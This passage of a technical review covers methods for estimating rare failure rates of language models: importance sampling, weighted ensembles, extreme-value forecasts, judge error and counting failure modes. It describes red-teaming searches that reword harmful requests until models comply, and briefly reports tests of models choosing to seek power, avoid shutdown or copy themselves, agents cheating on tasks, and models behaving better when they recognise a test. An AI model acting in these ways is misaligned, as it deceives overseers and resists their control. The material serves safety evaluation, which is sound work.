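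The method needs white-box access, and so far Angell and colleagues have applied it only to single answers from models that don't reason before answering. Their formula extends to reasoning and to longer conversations, but longer texts make the weights more unequal. Suppose the copy's probability for each token is typically 5% above or below the original's, independently of the other tokens. Then the weights of 100-token answers typically vary by a factor of about 1.6, and those of 10,000-token answers by a factor of about 150.

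### The same question in 25 wordings

A precise failure rate for one prompt may be a poor guide to the rate for the same question in other words. Angell and colleagues had the model Grok 3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective, and estimated the failure rate for every wording. This took about 500 answers per wording, or 3.9 million for each target model.

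Rewording often changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from about one in a million to 19%. Ordinary sampling confirmed the pattern on 100 of the requests. In 100 answers per wording, Llama 3.1 8B gave at least one harmful answer to 11% of these requests in their original wording and to 61% in the wording with the highest estimated failure rate. The share rose from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 5% to 31% for Phi-4.

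A tester with a budget of 10,000 queries for one question will probably learn more from 400 answers to each of 25 wordings than from 10,000 answers to a single wording.

### Moving effort to promising partial answers

An altered copy may seldom write some of the answers in which the original fails, and choosing a good copy takes extra work. Weighted ensemble sampling, which Liu and colleagues adapted from molecular simulation in October 2026, does without one. All the text comes from the original model, but the method pauses at intervals to shift effort towards partial answers that look likely to end in failure:

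1. The model starts $N$ answers to the same prompt, each with a weight of $1/N$, and writes the next few tokens of each.
2. An algorithm groups the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure.
3. Each group gets about the same number of places. The algorithm duplicates partial answers at random in small groups and drops some at random in large ones, then divides each group's total weight equally among its members.
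4. The model continues all the partial answers, and the process repeats until they are complete. The estimated failure rate is the total weight of the failures.

For example, 100 partial answers might have a weight of 0.01 each, with 95 that look ordinary and 5 that look risky. After step 3, there are 50 ordinary ones with a weight of 0.019 each and 50 risky ones with a weight of 0.001 each. If 10 of the risky ones end in failure and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.001, or 1%. At that rate, ordinary sampling would find one failure in 100 answers, on average.

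The estimate is unbiased no matter how the algorithm forms the groups, because duplicating and dropping leave each group's total weight unchanged. Bad grouping only makes the estimate noisier. Early in an answer, the judge's score is a poor predictor of how the answer will turn out, since a few harmless words can be followed by either a good or a bad answer. Liu and colleagues therefore group early partial answers by the model's activations and switch to the judge's score later.

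Their smallest target was a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories. In a reference test, about 12 of a million ordinary answers to one story opening were toxic. Each method then had 40 runs of 14,336 answers. In the table, the spread is the standard deviation of the estimates divided by the reference rate, and the gain is the number of ordinary answers that give the same precision as one answer from the method. The row for ordinary sampling and the gain for the altered copy are calculated from the other figures.

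| Method | Spread | Runs that found no failure | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 2.4 | 84% | 1 |
| Weighted ensemble, activations then score | 1.6 | 3% | 2.2 |
| Weighted ensemble, score only | 3.9 | 6% | 0.4 |
| Weighted ensemble, random groups | 5.6 | 91% | 0.2 |
| Altered copy, as in Angell and colleagues | 3.0 | 11% | 0.6 |

The best version was only about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling, and the estimate from a single run was still typically off by more than the rate itself. But nearly every run gave some estimate, whereas five out of six ordinary runs would have found nothing. The altered copy was less efficient than ordinary sampling here, although it was 10 to 20 times more efficient in the original paper. The gain in efficiency clearly depends on the task, and a spread calculated from 40 runs is uncertain when a few runs give very high estimates.

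Liu and colleagues also tested StrongREJECT requests on larger models. The table shows estimates for Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over five runs of 1,024 answers, and a reference rate from 10,000 ordinary answers.

| Type of request | Reference rate | Altered copy | Weighted ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation | 2.59% | 1.79% | 2.23% |
| Hate and harassment | 3.79% | 2.13% | 3.19% |
| Illegal goods | 0.25% | 0.57% | 0.31% |

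The weighted ensemble came closer in all three cases, but these failures are not rare. With 1,024 ordinary answers to the disinformation request, the standard error would be 0.5 percentage points, about the same as the spread of the weighted ensemble's estimates.

The weighted ensemble has a clearer advantage when a developer changes the definition of a failure after the test. Liu and colleagues lowered the cut-off for a toxic story and recalculated the estimates from the answers they already had. The lower cut-off raised the true rate from 44 to 289 in a million. The altered copy's estimate was 58% too low, because the copy had concentrated on the most toxic stories. Estimates from the versions of the weighted ensemble that used activations were off by about 1% to 2%.

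Grouping by activations requires white-box access. The version that uses only the judge's score doesn't, but it does require the target model to continue a partial answer, which not every commercial service allows.

### Measuring the effect of fine-tuning

Developers often fine-tune a model (train it further on selected examples) to make a failure rarer, and may then be unable to measure how rare it has become. In *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026) measure the failure rate on a related version that fails more often and extrapolate to the version of interest. Their method needs the token probabilities of the model before and after fine-tuning. On code-writing tasks for versions of Qwen3-8B, 37 of 41 estimates were within a factor of three of direct counts, for rates as low as a few in 100,000. Each measurement used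 about 1,000 answers with a verdict from the judge, plus up to about 2,600 without one. On one task, the more failure-prone version hardly ever produced the kinds of faulty code that the fine-tuned model wrote. Reweighting the failure-prone version's answers gave estimates 60 to 80 times too low, while extrapolation came within about 30%.

Developers who want examples of a rare behaviour more than its rate can use the method in *BLOOM-WILT* (Skapars and Manino, 2026), which extends the Bloom tool by using the target model's token probabilities. It drew out more of the tested behaviour than Bloom alone in 30 of 32 tests of 100 scenarios each. The tests used four models with about 3 to 4.5 billion parameters.

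### Which safe-looking prompts to sample again

When a tester has thousands of prompts, even 500 answers to each may be too many. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (September 2026), which found hundreds of prompts that failed only after five safe answers, also tested a way to choose which prompts to sample again that requires only black-box access. It tested the method on Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3n E4B (about 4 billion effective parameters), using prompts from AIRBench, a safety benchmark based on regulations and company policies.

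Sampling more answers per prompt barely changed the overall failure rate. For Qwen, the rate was 7.50% with five answers per prompt and 7.54% with 150, but the number of prompts with at least one failure doubled from 771 to 1,554. Five answers were far too few to find all the prompts that could fail, although they were enough to measure the overall failure rate.

To choose prompts for deeper sampling, the tester trains a classifier on the first five answers to every prompt. The classifier's inputs are the prompt's embedding and simple text features, such as length and readability. It learns which kinds of prompt tend to fail, then ranks the prompts that haven't failed yet. The tester draws 150 new answers for each prompt in the top tenth.

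| | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 3n E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts with no failure in five answers | 4,923 | 5,610 |
| Of these, prompts that failed in deeper sampling | 790 | 214 |
| Share of those found in the top tenth | 25.4% | 18.7% |
| Queries per prompt found, by rank | 370 | 2,100 |
| Queries per prompt found, at random | 940 | 3,900 |

Failures evidently cluster by meaning, since a much simpler rule did nearly as well as the classifier. The rule ranks prompts by their similarity to the five nearest prompts that had already failed. For Qwen, it found 2.4 times as many hidden failures as random choice, compared with 2.5 times for the classifier. For Gemma, the rule found 1.7 times as many and the classifier 1.9 times.

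Giving 150 answers to a random tenth of the prompts is a weak baseline, though. With the same 74,000 queries, a tester could draw 15 more answers for every one of Qwen's 4,923 prompts. The tester would then have a 54% chance of catching a prompt that fails 5% of the time, compared with 10% when sampling only a random tenth more deeply. At a failure rate of 1%, the chances are 14% and 8%. Spreading the queries evenly might therefore find more of these prompts than the classifier's top tenth does. Concentrating on a few prompts makes more sense when failures are so rare that 15 answers would seldom include one.

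### Forecasting the riskiest of a million prompts

A developer may have a thousand test prompts and expect a million from users. Even if every test prompt is fairly safe, some of the million will probably be riskier than any of the thousand. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses extreme value theory to forecast how risky the riskiest user prompt will be. Engineers use the same branch of statistics to decide how high to build a flood wall.

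The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the failure rate $r$ for each test prompt.
2. Convert each rate to a score, $\psi = -\ln(-\ln r)$, which rises with the risk.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share $S$ of test prompts that score at least as high, and fit a straight line, $\ln S = a\psi + b$.
4. For the riskiest of $n$ prompts, set $S$ to $1/n$, read the score off the line and convert it back to a failure rate.

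Step 4 gives

$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + b}{a}, \qquad r_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}$$

The highest values in large samples from many distributions follow one of three patterns. For one, the Gumbel distribution, the tail is a straight line on this scale. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow this pattern, and use only the ten highest scores because the line may not fit ordinary prompts.

Suppose a developer has 1,000 test prompts, and the fitted line gives a failure rate of one in 10,000 ($10^{-4}$) for the tenth-riskiest prompt and one in 1,000 ($10^{-3}$) for the riskiest. The tenth-riskiest of 1,000 prompts stands in for the riskiest of 100, so a tenfold increase in prompts multiplied the exponent by 3/4. Because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase does the same, and the forecast failure rate for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts is $10^{-2.25}$, or about one in 180.

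| Number of prompts | Forecast failure rate of the riskiest prompt |
|---|---|
| 1,000 (the test set) | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 | 2.1% |
| 1 million | 5.4% |
| 1 billion | 29% |

The riskiest prompt isn't necessarily where most of the failures come from. If the model answers each of the million prompts once, the line implies about five failures among the riskiest 10,000 prompts, and the ten riskiest account for only about 0.3 of them. Jones and colleagues likewise found that a failure somewhere can be very likely even when no single prompt has a high failure rate. They therefore also forecast the chance of at least one failure among $n$ prompts, which is

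$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - r_i)$$

### Getting the rates for the forecast

The forecast depends on accurate failure rates for the riskiest test prompts, which can take a great many queries to measure. In the example, a tester using ordinary sampling would need about 100,000 answers to find ten failures on the tenth-riskiest prompt, and wouldn't know in advance which prompt that was.

Jones and colleagues mostly avoided this computation by calculating the probability of one fixed bad answer to each prompt. This takes a single forward pass and access to log-probabilities, but it covers only that wording. Angell and colleagues suggest using their own estimates instead, since these cover any answer the judge would mark as harmful.

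In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues did sample repeatedly, drawing 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts from Claude 3.5 Haiku, whose size is undisclosed. Their forecasts of the riskiest prompt's failure rate were typically within a factor of 1.5. But these failures were common enough to show up in a few hundred answers, and the forecasts covered at most 10,000 prompts. A forecast from 1,000 prompts with 100 answers each takes 100,000 queries, which would cost about $5,000 for 1,000-token answers from GPT-6 Astra. Jones and colleagues note that a tester could save much of this by stopping early on prompts that are unlikely to be among the ten riskiest.

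### How accurate the forecasts were

The main tests used model-written requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics, with 100,000 prompts per topic. The targets were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base models behind them, all of undisclosed size. Jones and colleagues made forecasts using 100 to 1,000 prompts and checked them against up to 90,000 others. When forecasting the chance of at least one failure, they checked against up to 500,000 simulated prompts. They compared their method with a simpler one that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The table converts their average errors on a logarithmic scale into the typical factor by which a forecast was off.

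| Quantity forecast | Ten highest scores | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the bad answer for the riskiest prompt | 47 | 235 |
| Share of prompts above a chosen level of risk | 6 | 4,500 |
| Chance of at least one bad answer, from 1,000 test prompts | 19 | 330 |

These are large errors, although the probabilities range over many orders of magnitude. Increasing the number of test prompts from 100 to 1,000 reduced the typical error in forecasts for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts from a factor of 140 to a factor of 19.

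Anthropic's *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, a summary for general readers, gives a more favorable figure. When the researchers forecast from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten. With 1,000 test prompts and the same target, the average error was a factor of 16, so some of the other forecasts must have been off by far more than a factor of ten.

The direction of the errors also matters, because a forecast that is too low makes the model look safer than it is. The method underestimated the risk of the riskiest prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the bell curve.

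In a second set of tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to seek power, avoid shutdown or copy itself elsewhere. The prompts were 100,000 different standing instructions, such as to act as a legal or medical assistant. The forecast probability of the bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the bell-curve forecast. The advantage was smaller, with errors of 0.14 and 0.18, when no test prompt had yet made the model favour the bad option, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

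Forecasts can also help a tester choose a model to write test prompts. Jones and colleagues compared a cheap model with a better one that cost 10 to 100 times as much per prompt, and forecast which would find the riskier prompt for the same money. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often. When the two models' results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

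None of these tests reached the scale of a large product. The longest forecasts covered a little under three orders of magnitude, from 100 prompts to 90,000, because checking a forecast for a billion prompts would require running all of them. The 29% in the worked example is a forecast for six orders of magnitude more prompts than its test set contained, so it depends almost entirely on the line staying straight.

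### When users' prompts differ from the test set

All these forecasts assume that test prompts and users' prompts come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues didn't study what happens when the distributions differ, but the formula gives the effect in simple cases.

If users send every kind of high-risk prompt ten times as often as it appears in the test set, the riskiest of a million prompts they send will be about as risky as the riskiest of ten million in the original forecast. In the worked example, its failure rate would be 11% instead of 5.4%. A developer who suspects such a mismatch can allow for it by forecasting for a larger number of prompts.

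A new kind of prompt can make the forecast far too low. Suppose one in 10,000 prompts is in a language that the test set doesn't include, and the model fails on 30% of them. Among a million prompts, about 100 will be in that language, and they will add about 30 failures to the five forecast. Adding more test prompts of the existing kinds wouldn't reveal the problem.

Even a test set drawn from real use could miss this group. A random sample of 1,000 messages would have a 90% chance of containing none from the group, and the forecast would then be just as wrong, even though test prompts and real use had the same distribution. The ten highest scores are informative only if they already include scores from the riskiest kinds of prompt.

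Angell and colleagues tested a related forecast on their reworded requests. They used 30% of the 7,725 wordings to predict how likely the other 70% were to include one above a given level of risk, and the predictions were close. But with 25 wordings per request, a random split puts versions of nearly every request in both parts. The test shows that the forecast works for new wordings of familiar requests, which is easier than predicting the risk of new requests.

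Jones and colleagues recommend building test sets from past use or a small trial release, and updating the forecast as real prompts come in. OpenAI already estimates how often behaviours occur on prompts like those of its users, but Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI's simulation becomes less informative as the behaviour gets rarer. Recent prompts also don't predict deliberate misuse well, because attackers change their prompts when the old ones stop working.

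## Checking that the failures found are real, distinct and likely

A list of a thousand failures can be misleading. Most of the entries may be good answers that the judge wrongly flagged, many may be the same failure in different words, and some may occur only on inputs that no user would write. An empty list can also be misleading, because the search may have missed the inputs that cause failures.

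### When most alarms are false

Suppose a model gives a million answers, 100 of which are failures, and a judge flags 95% of the failures and 1% of the good answers. The judge then flags 95 failures and 9,999 good answers. Fewer than 1% of the flagged answers are failures, even though the judge classifies about 99% of all answers correctly.

In general, let $\pi$ be the failure rate, $s$ the share of failures the judge catches and $f$ the share of good answers it wrongly flags. The share of alarms that are real, called precision, is

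$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

In the last column of the table, a second judge checks only the answers that the first judge flagged. It has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently.

| Failure rate | Real alarms, one judge | Real alarms, two judges |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 91% | 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 49% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.9% | 47% |
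| 1 in 1 million | 0.01% | 0.9% |

In the example, the second judge runs on only 1% of the answers, so it could use nearly 100 times as much compute per answer as the first without using more in total. It leaves about 190 alarms, 90 of them real. A person who needs two minutes per answer could check those in about six hours, compared with 336 hours for everything the first judge flagged. But if the second judge repeats half of the first one's mistakes, about 5,000 false alarms remain and fewer than 2% of the alarms are real.

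A second stage also can't recover the five failures that the first judge missed. A person would have to read about 200,000 unflagged answers to find one of them. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether agents cheat on tasks, describes a manual audit of 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs that found three false alarms and no misses. Finding no misses in 50 runs is still consistent with cheating in up to 6% of the unflagged runs.

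A tester who wants only the failure rate might hope to skip the second stage and correct for the judge's errors with a formula. If the judge flags a share $F$ of all answers, the true rate is

$$\pi = \frac{F - f}{s - f}$$

In the example, $F$ is 1.0094%, and the formula gives the correct 100 failures per million. But if $f$ were 0.99% instead of 1%, the same $F$ would mean 206 failures per million. Measuring $f$ to within 0.01 percentage points takes about a million good answers with reliable labels. The correction is therefore useful only when failures are not much rarer than false alarms.

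### How accurate judges are

Judges often agree well with people on test sets that contain plenty of failures. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), the majority verdict of a panel of five judge models matched that of three people on 92.2% of 500 answers. Kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.82 between the panel and the people and 0.84 among the people. However, a panel of five needs five judge runs per answer. On 80 examples, *Chain of Risk* (2026) also found that judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

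Samples this small can't reliably distinguish a judge that wrongly flags 1% of good answers from one that flags 0.1%. In the example above, the first judge would produce 9,999 false alarms and the second 1,000.

A judge can also agree with people on most answers and still make one kind of error far more often than the other. *SARSteer* (2025), a study of models that accept audio, reports a judge that agreed with people on 90.8% of 500 answers. It missed only 3 of 186 unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 43 of 314 safe ones, or 14%. All 43 were refusals that went on to discuss the subject, for instance by explaining why the request was dangerous. If one answer in 10,000 were unsafe, a judge with this error rate would produce about 137,000 false alarms per million answers.

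Other judges mostly err by missing failures. *UDHRBench* (2026) used language models to look for answers that conflict with human rights. With one set of instructions, one judge, Fanar, missed about 20 violations for every answer it wrongly flagged. Adding examples to the instructions reduced the ratio to about five to one.

Judges' errors also depend on the subject and the wording. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that judges were poor at spotting unsafe financial advice and better at spotting violent content. *Who Judges the Judges?* (2026) is a Chinese benchmark with 35,508 answers to altered questions. The alterations increased judges' errors in 45 of 49 combinations of judge and risk category. A judge's accuracy on a standard test set may therefore be a poor guide to its accuracy on the output of a search.

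### From 312 failures to 19

*Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (Moshood, Bolante and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models that refuse a harmful request will comply with a variant of it. A program made 1,836 variants of 97 harmful requests from a benchmark, for example by replacing words or paraphrasing. Sending the originals and variants to Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, both of undisclosed size, took 3,866 queries with black-box access. Three judge models voted on whether each answer was a refusal. In 312 cases, a model refused the original request but apparently complied with a variant. Three researchers reviewed all 312 cases by hand and confirmed 19 of them, or 6%.

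In about half of the 312 cases, the variant no longer asked for what made the original harmful, so a helpful answer was not a failure. In a sample of 150 variants, 89% kept the harmful intent, compared with only 28% of the flagged variants. A model is more likely to answer a request that has lost its harmful meaning, so searching for answered requests tends to pick out faulty tests. A tester therefore has to check the flagged variants themselves, because the quality of the whole set doesn't show how good they are.

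Running the tests again would not have exposed the false alarms. When Moshood and colleagues repeated each flagged query four times, the judges again counted about 80% of the answers as compliant. Human review isn't perfect either. The researchers' kappa on the flagged cases was 0.56, and because they reviewed only those cases, they would not have seen any failures the judges missed.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) suggests that adding more judges may not help much. One judge flagged answers from four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and people labelled 6,642 of the flagged answers. Four other judges then acted as second-stage judges, assessing a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers. On average, they did only slightly better than a coin toss. Their mistakes also overlapped, and one judge was right on only 17% of the answers that all the other judges got wrong.

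These results are probably worse than a tester would get with the best current models as judges, because the four judges were specialised and mostly older models. The human labellers also counted an answer as harmful if it tried to comply, even if its content was wrong. A judge with a stricter definition of harm would be marked wrong on such answers even if it applied that definition correctly.

### Searches that learn to fool the judge

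A search that uses the judge's verdicts may learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, so false alarms can become more common as the search runs. Suppose one test in 1,000 makes the target model fail, and one in 100 draws a good answer that the judge wrongly flags. Random testing then gives ten false alarms for every real failure. If a test-writing model learns to write mainly tests that trigger these false alarms, nearly all the failures it appears to find will be false, even though the judge wrongly flags only about 1% of good answers to ordinary tests.

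Drawing many answers per request can have the same effect without any training, because each one is another chance for the judge to flag a good answer by mistake. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Best-of-N had the highest measured success rate. This method draws up to 10,000 answers per request and keeps the one a judge rates most harmful. After the researchers multiplied each method's success rate by the judge's precision on its outputs, Best-of-N had the lowest rate. For several methods, human ratings of harm didn't consistently rise as the search went on.

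The paper recommends collecting several flagged answers per request instead of stopping at the first, so that at least one is more likely to be real. A tester can also keep a second judge that the search never uses, and have people check samples from both the start of the search and late in it. If the share of real failures is lower in the late samples, the search is probably learning the mistakes of the judge it uses.

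### Describing what failures have in common

Even when every failure is real, a developer can't easily act on a thousand separate examples. Tong, Jones and Steinhardt (2023), in *Mass-Producing Failures of Multimodal Systems with Language Models*, built an early system for turning examples into descriptions, called MultiMon. It looked for failures in CLIP, a model whose text encoder turns sentences into embeddings. Many image generators relied on this encoder, which has well under a billion parameters. MultiMon works in three steps:

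1. **Collect examples.** It compares every pair of sentences in a large collection and keeps the 150 pairs with the most similar CLIP embeddings, among those that a second embedding model considers different. "A table with a few cups" and "a table with many cups" could form such a pair. If two sentences with different meanings lead to the same image, at least one image must be wrong, so this step needs no answer key.
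2. **Describe the patterns.** GPT-4 reads the pairs and lists the types of failure they suggest, in enough detail for someone to write new examples.
3. **Test the descriptions.** GPT-4 writes 82 new pairs from each description, and MultiMon measures how many have a CLIP similarity above 0.88.

The last step tests whether a description of a failure leads to new failures. A vague or mistaken description produces few, however convincing it sounds. MultiMon found 14 types of failure, including ignoring negation, quantities and positions. For 12 of them, at least half of the new pairs passed the threshold. When GPT-4 generated descriptions of CLIP's weaknesses without seeing the pairs, they covered only 2 of the 14 types and had an average success rate of 29%.

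High similarity between embeddings doesn't prove that an image will be wrong, so Tong and colleagues also generated images for 100 of MultiMon's pairs and for 100 pairs from a version that started with random sentences. Two of the researchers labelled the images without knowing which version the pairs came from. At least one image was wrong for 80% of MultiMon's pairs and 20% of the others.

The search never ran an image generator, which could take over a minute per output. The method needed CLIP's embeddings, but only black-box access to the image generators. It is harder to apply to a chatbot, because usually no single embedding determines the answer. Tong and colleagues left it to later work to find a low-compute way of detecting mistaken agreement between a language model's answers.

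### When the categories are unstable

*Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (Beesetty, 2026) shows how much failure categories can depend on the procedure used to assign them. Twelve models, ranging from small open models to DeepSeek-V4-Pro with 1.6 trillion total parameters, made 2,376 attempts at school mathematics problems in eleven languages. A judge model checked each wrong answer for evidence of several categories, and a program assigned the first category that matched. One category was "compositional collapse", in which a model identifies a necessary detail and then drops or misuses it.

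Half of the failures showed evidence of more than one category, so changing the order in which the program checked the categories moved the share of failures labelled compositional collapse from 26% to 76%. Native speakers agreed almost perfectly with the judge on which answers were correct (kappa 0.93), but hardly at all on which failures were compositional collapse (kappa 0.09).

Better instructions removed much of this disagreement. When the judge received the same definition, example and question as the people, its kappa with a second group of native speakers rose from 0.15 to 0.64, compared with 0.66 between the two groups of people. Some of the remaining disagreement came from faulty tests. Two translations had lost a necessary clause, so the models solved a different problem from the one in the answer key, and the judge recorded a reasoning failure.

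### Counting distinct failures

The number of groups is a poor measure of variety if nearly all the failures are in one group. A better one is the effective number of groups. If $p_i$ is the share of failures in group $i$, it is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_i p_i^2}$$

The effective number is 10 when 100 failures are spread evenly over ten groups, but only 1.2 when 91 of them are in one group and the other nine groups have one each.

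Comparing two methods or two models also requires equal numbers of failures, because a larger collection of failures will usually form more groups even if the models fail in the same ways. When Huang and colleagues grouped the failures that ProbeLLM found, models with higher error rates had more groups (correlation 0.86). They interpret this as greater diversity, but the larger number of failures could also explain it.

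All of these scores depend on first removing false alarms, because the judge's mistakes can look like new kinds of failure. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that its best results came from enforcing variety, category coverage and validation together, and warns against relying only on the number of discoveries.

### Whether users would write the input

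A common check for unnatural inputs is perplexity. If a language model gives the $T$ tokens of a text the probabilities $p_1, \ldots, p_T$, its perplexity is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p_t\right)$$

Perplexity can help filter out unrealistic requests because it is low for ordinary prose and very high for random strings of tokens. Moshood and colleagues rejected any variant with more than twice the perplexity of the original request, as measured by the small model GPT-2. For most kinds of change, they also required an embedding similar to the original's. People still found only 66% of the sampled variants understandable. A perplexity limit can also reject real messages because of their typing errors, and accept fluent questions that nobody would ask.

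Comparing inputs with real traffic is more informative. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), Kaur, of the security company APIsec, compared two benchmarks of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries. The benchmark prompts had an average similarity of about 0.18 to each other but under 0.06 to the real queries, on a scale where 1 means identical. The real queries were a sample of ordinary use, so the benchmarks may still be realistic tests of deliberate misuse. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

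An exact prompt will probably never recur, so its frequency in real traffic is of little use. A described group of inputs, such as a category from abstractive red-teaming, is easier to count in logged messages. But if none of 9,089 messages fits the description, the group could still make up 0.03% of traffic, or about 330 messages a day on a service that handles a million daily.

An answer may be unlikely even when the question is ordinary. In *Output Scouting*, Bell and Fonseca (2024) asked the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 whether to ignore a court summons. Of 1,000 answers sampled normally, 6 gave catastrophically bad advice. Changing how the program sampled tokens raised this to 19 and 28 in two other sets of 1,000. The method requires token probabilities, which they used to calculate each answer's normalised probability under the model's original settings.

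This number is the reciprocal of the answer's perplexity, so it measures how natural the wording is for the model, not the probability that a user will see the answer. A 50-token answer with a normalised probability of 0.5 has about one chance in $10^{15}$ of appearing in exactly that wording. The 6 failures in 1,000 ordinary answers better indicate what users would see.

### What it means to find nothing

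If a model passes every test in a random sample of inputs, this bounds its failure rate only on the distribution the inputs came from. Kaur calculates that a model with no failures on 520 prompts, the size of a well-known benchmark, has a failure rate below 0.57% with 95% confidence. But users may send kinds of prompts that the benchmark doesn't include, and the model could fail on all of them.

The limit is weaker if the prompts resemble each other. When prompts come in groups of $m$ and results within a group have a correlation of $\rho$, the effective number of prompts is roughly

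$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

With groups of ten and a correlation of 0.1, 520 prompts are worth about 274, and the limit rises to about 1.1%.

A test that finds no failures can still be strong evidence for the lower of two possible failure rates if both are fairly high. Suppose a model fails either 1% or 0.5% of the time, and the tester considers both rates equally likely. After 520 prompts without a failure, the probability of the higher rate falls to 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, it falls only to 44%.

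An adaptive search that finds nothing sets no such limit. Its queries don't come from a stated distribution, and each depends on the results of earlier ones. Kaur argues that a whole search should count as a single trial, however many queries it uses. Let $q_1$ be the probability that the search would find a failure in an unsafe model, and $q_0$ the probability that it would report one in an acceptable model. Finding nothing multiplies the odds that the model is unsafe by

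$$\frac{1-q_1}{1-q_0}$$

If $q_1$ is 0.9 and $q_0$ is 0.1, the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. If $q_0$ is 0.85, it falls only to 40%, because the search reports failures in nearly every model.

To estimate $q_1$, a tester can run the search on models that are known to have the failure. Anthropic did this with Bloom, which detected nine of ten behaviours planted in models through hidden instructions. With only ten cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be as low as 55%. Planted failures may also be easier to find than natural ones, and the real $q_1$ would be lower still if the target model behaves better when it recognises a test.

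### Estimating the failure modes still undiscovered

Casper describes two aims for dealing with unforeseen failures: reduce their number, and infer how many might remain. Ecologists do something similar to the second when they estimate how many species they haven't yet seen. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme applied ecologists' methods to software testing, treating each test input as an observation and each kind of behaviour as a species.

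The Good–Turing method is the simplest way to estimate the chance that the next failure belongs to a new failure mode. It uses the share of failures that are the only one of their mode. Suppose 20,000 random queries produce 200 failures in 12 modes, five of which appear only once. The estimated chance that the next failure belongs to a new mode is 5/200, or 2.5%, and the estimated chance that the next query reveals one is 5/20,000, or one in 4,000.

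*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guarantee for this estimate when the $N$ observations are independent. With a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, the error is no more than

$$\frac{1}{N} + 2.42\sqrt{\frac{\ln(4/\gamma)}{N}}$$

With 200 failures, the error is guaranteed to be at most 36 percentage points at 95% confidence. Guaranteeing an error below two points takes about 64,000 failures. The guarantee holds for any distribution, so the error is usually much smaller.

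The number of undiscovered modes is harder to estimate than their combined probability. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) has a formula for counting the different meanings among a model's answers, which would give a total of 12.3 modes in this example. Chao1, another standard estimator from ecology, gives about 18. Even if the undiscovered modes have a small combined probability, there can be many very rare ones, and a developer may care most about one of those.

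In one real example, the rarest types of failure were slow to appear. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examined 3,211 failed runs of systems in which several language models work together, sorted them into 26 detailed types, and then checked how many of those types smaller random samples would have revealed.

| Failed runs sampled | Types found, on average |
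|---|---|
| 50 | 80.8% |
| 200 | 91.9% |
| 500 | 95.4% |
| 2,000 | 99.2% |

Fifty runs were enough to find all 11 of the broader categories. But the percentages are shares of the types found in the full set, so they leave out any types absent from all 3,211 runs. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) points out that most published lists of failure types give only a final count, without showing how the count grew with sample size.

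These methods are unreliable for adaptive searches, because such a search looks for more failures like the ones it has found. *Next-token functional estimation* (2026) gives an example where the Good–Turing estimate is badly wrong. Suppose a search always collects two or three failures of one mode before moving to a mode it hasn't seen before. About 40% of its failures will be the first of their mode, but almost no mode will appear only once, so the estimate will be close to zero.

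A tester can avoid this by setting aside part of the query budget for random inputs and using only those for the estimate. But when failures are rare, the random part may contain too few for a useful estimate of undiscovered modes. If it contains no failures, the Good–Turing estimate is zero, and the tester has only the limit of about $3/n$ on the overall failure rate for that distribution.

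## Using the failures found to fix the model

Developers can use confirmed failures to repair a model, but they also need to test the repair. A repaired model may correctly handle the inputs it used to fail on but still fail on similar ones, or it may start to fail on inputs it used to handle well.

### The repair loop

A careful repair has five steps:

1. Group the confirmed failures into failure modes.
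2. Set aside some failures from each mode, so that the repair can't use them.
3. Choose a fix and apply it.
4. Retest the model on the failures set aside, on new inputs that fit the description of each mode, and on ordinary tasks.
5. Add any new failures to the list and start again.

A random split in step 2 can make the retest too easy. If 20 failures are rewordings of one question, some will be used for the repair and others held out, and the repaired model can pass the held-out ones by memorizing the answer. Errors also cluster on related passages, as results from the search method SEA showed, so holding out whole questions or topics is safer.

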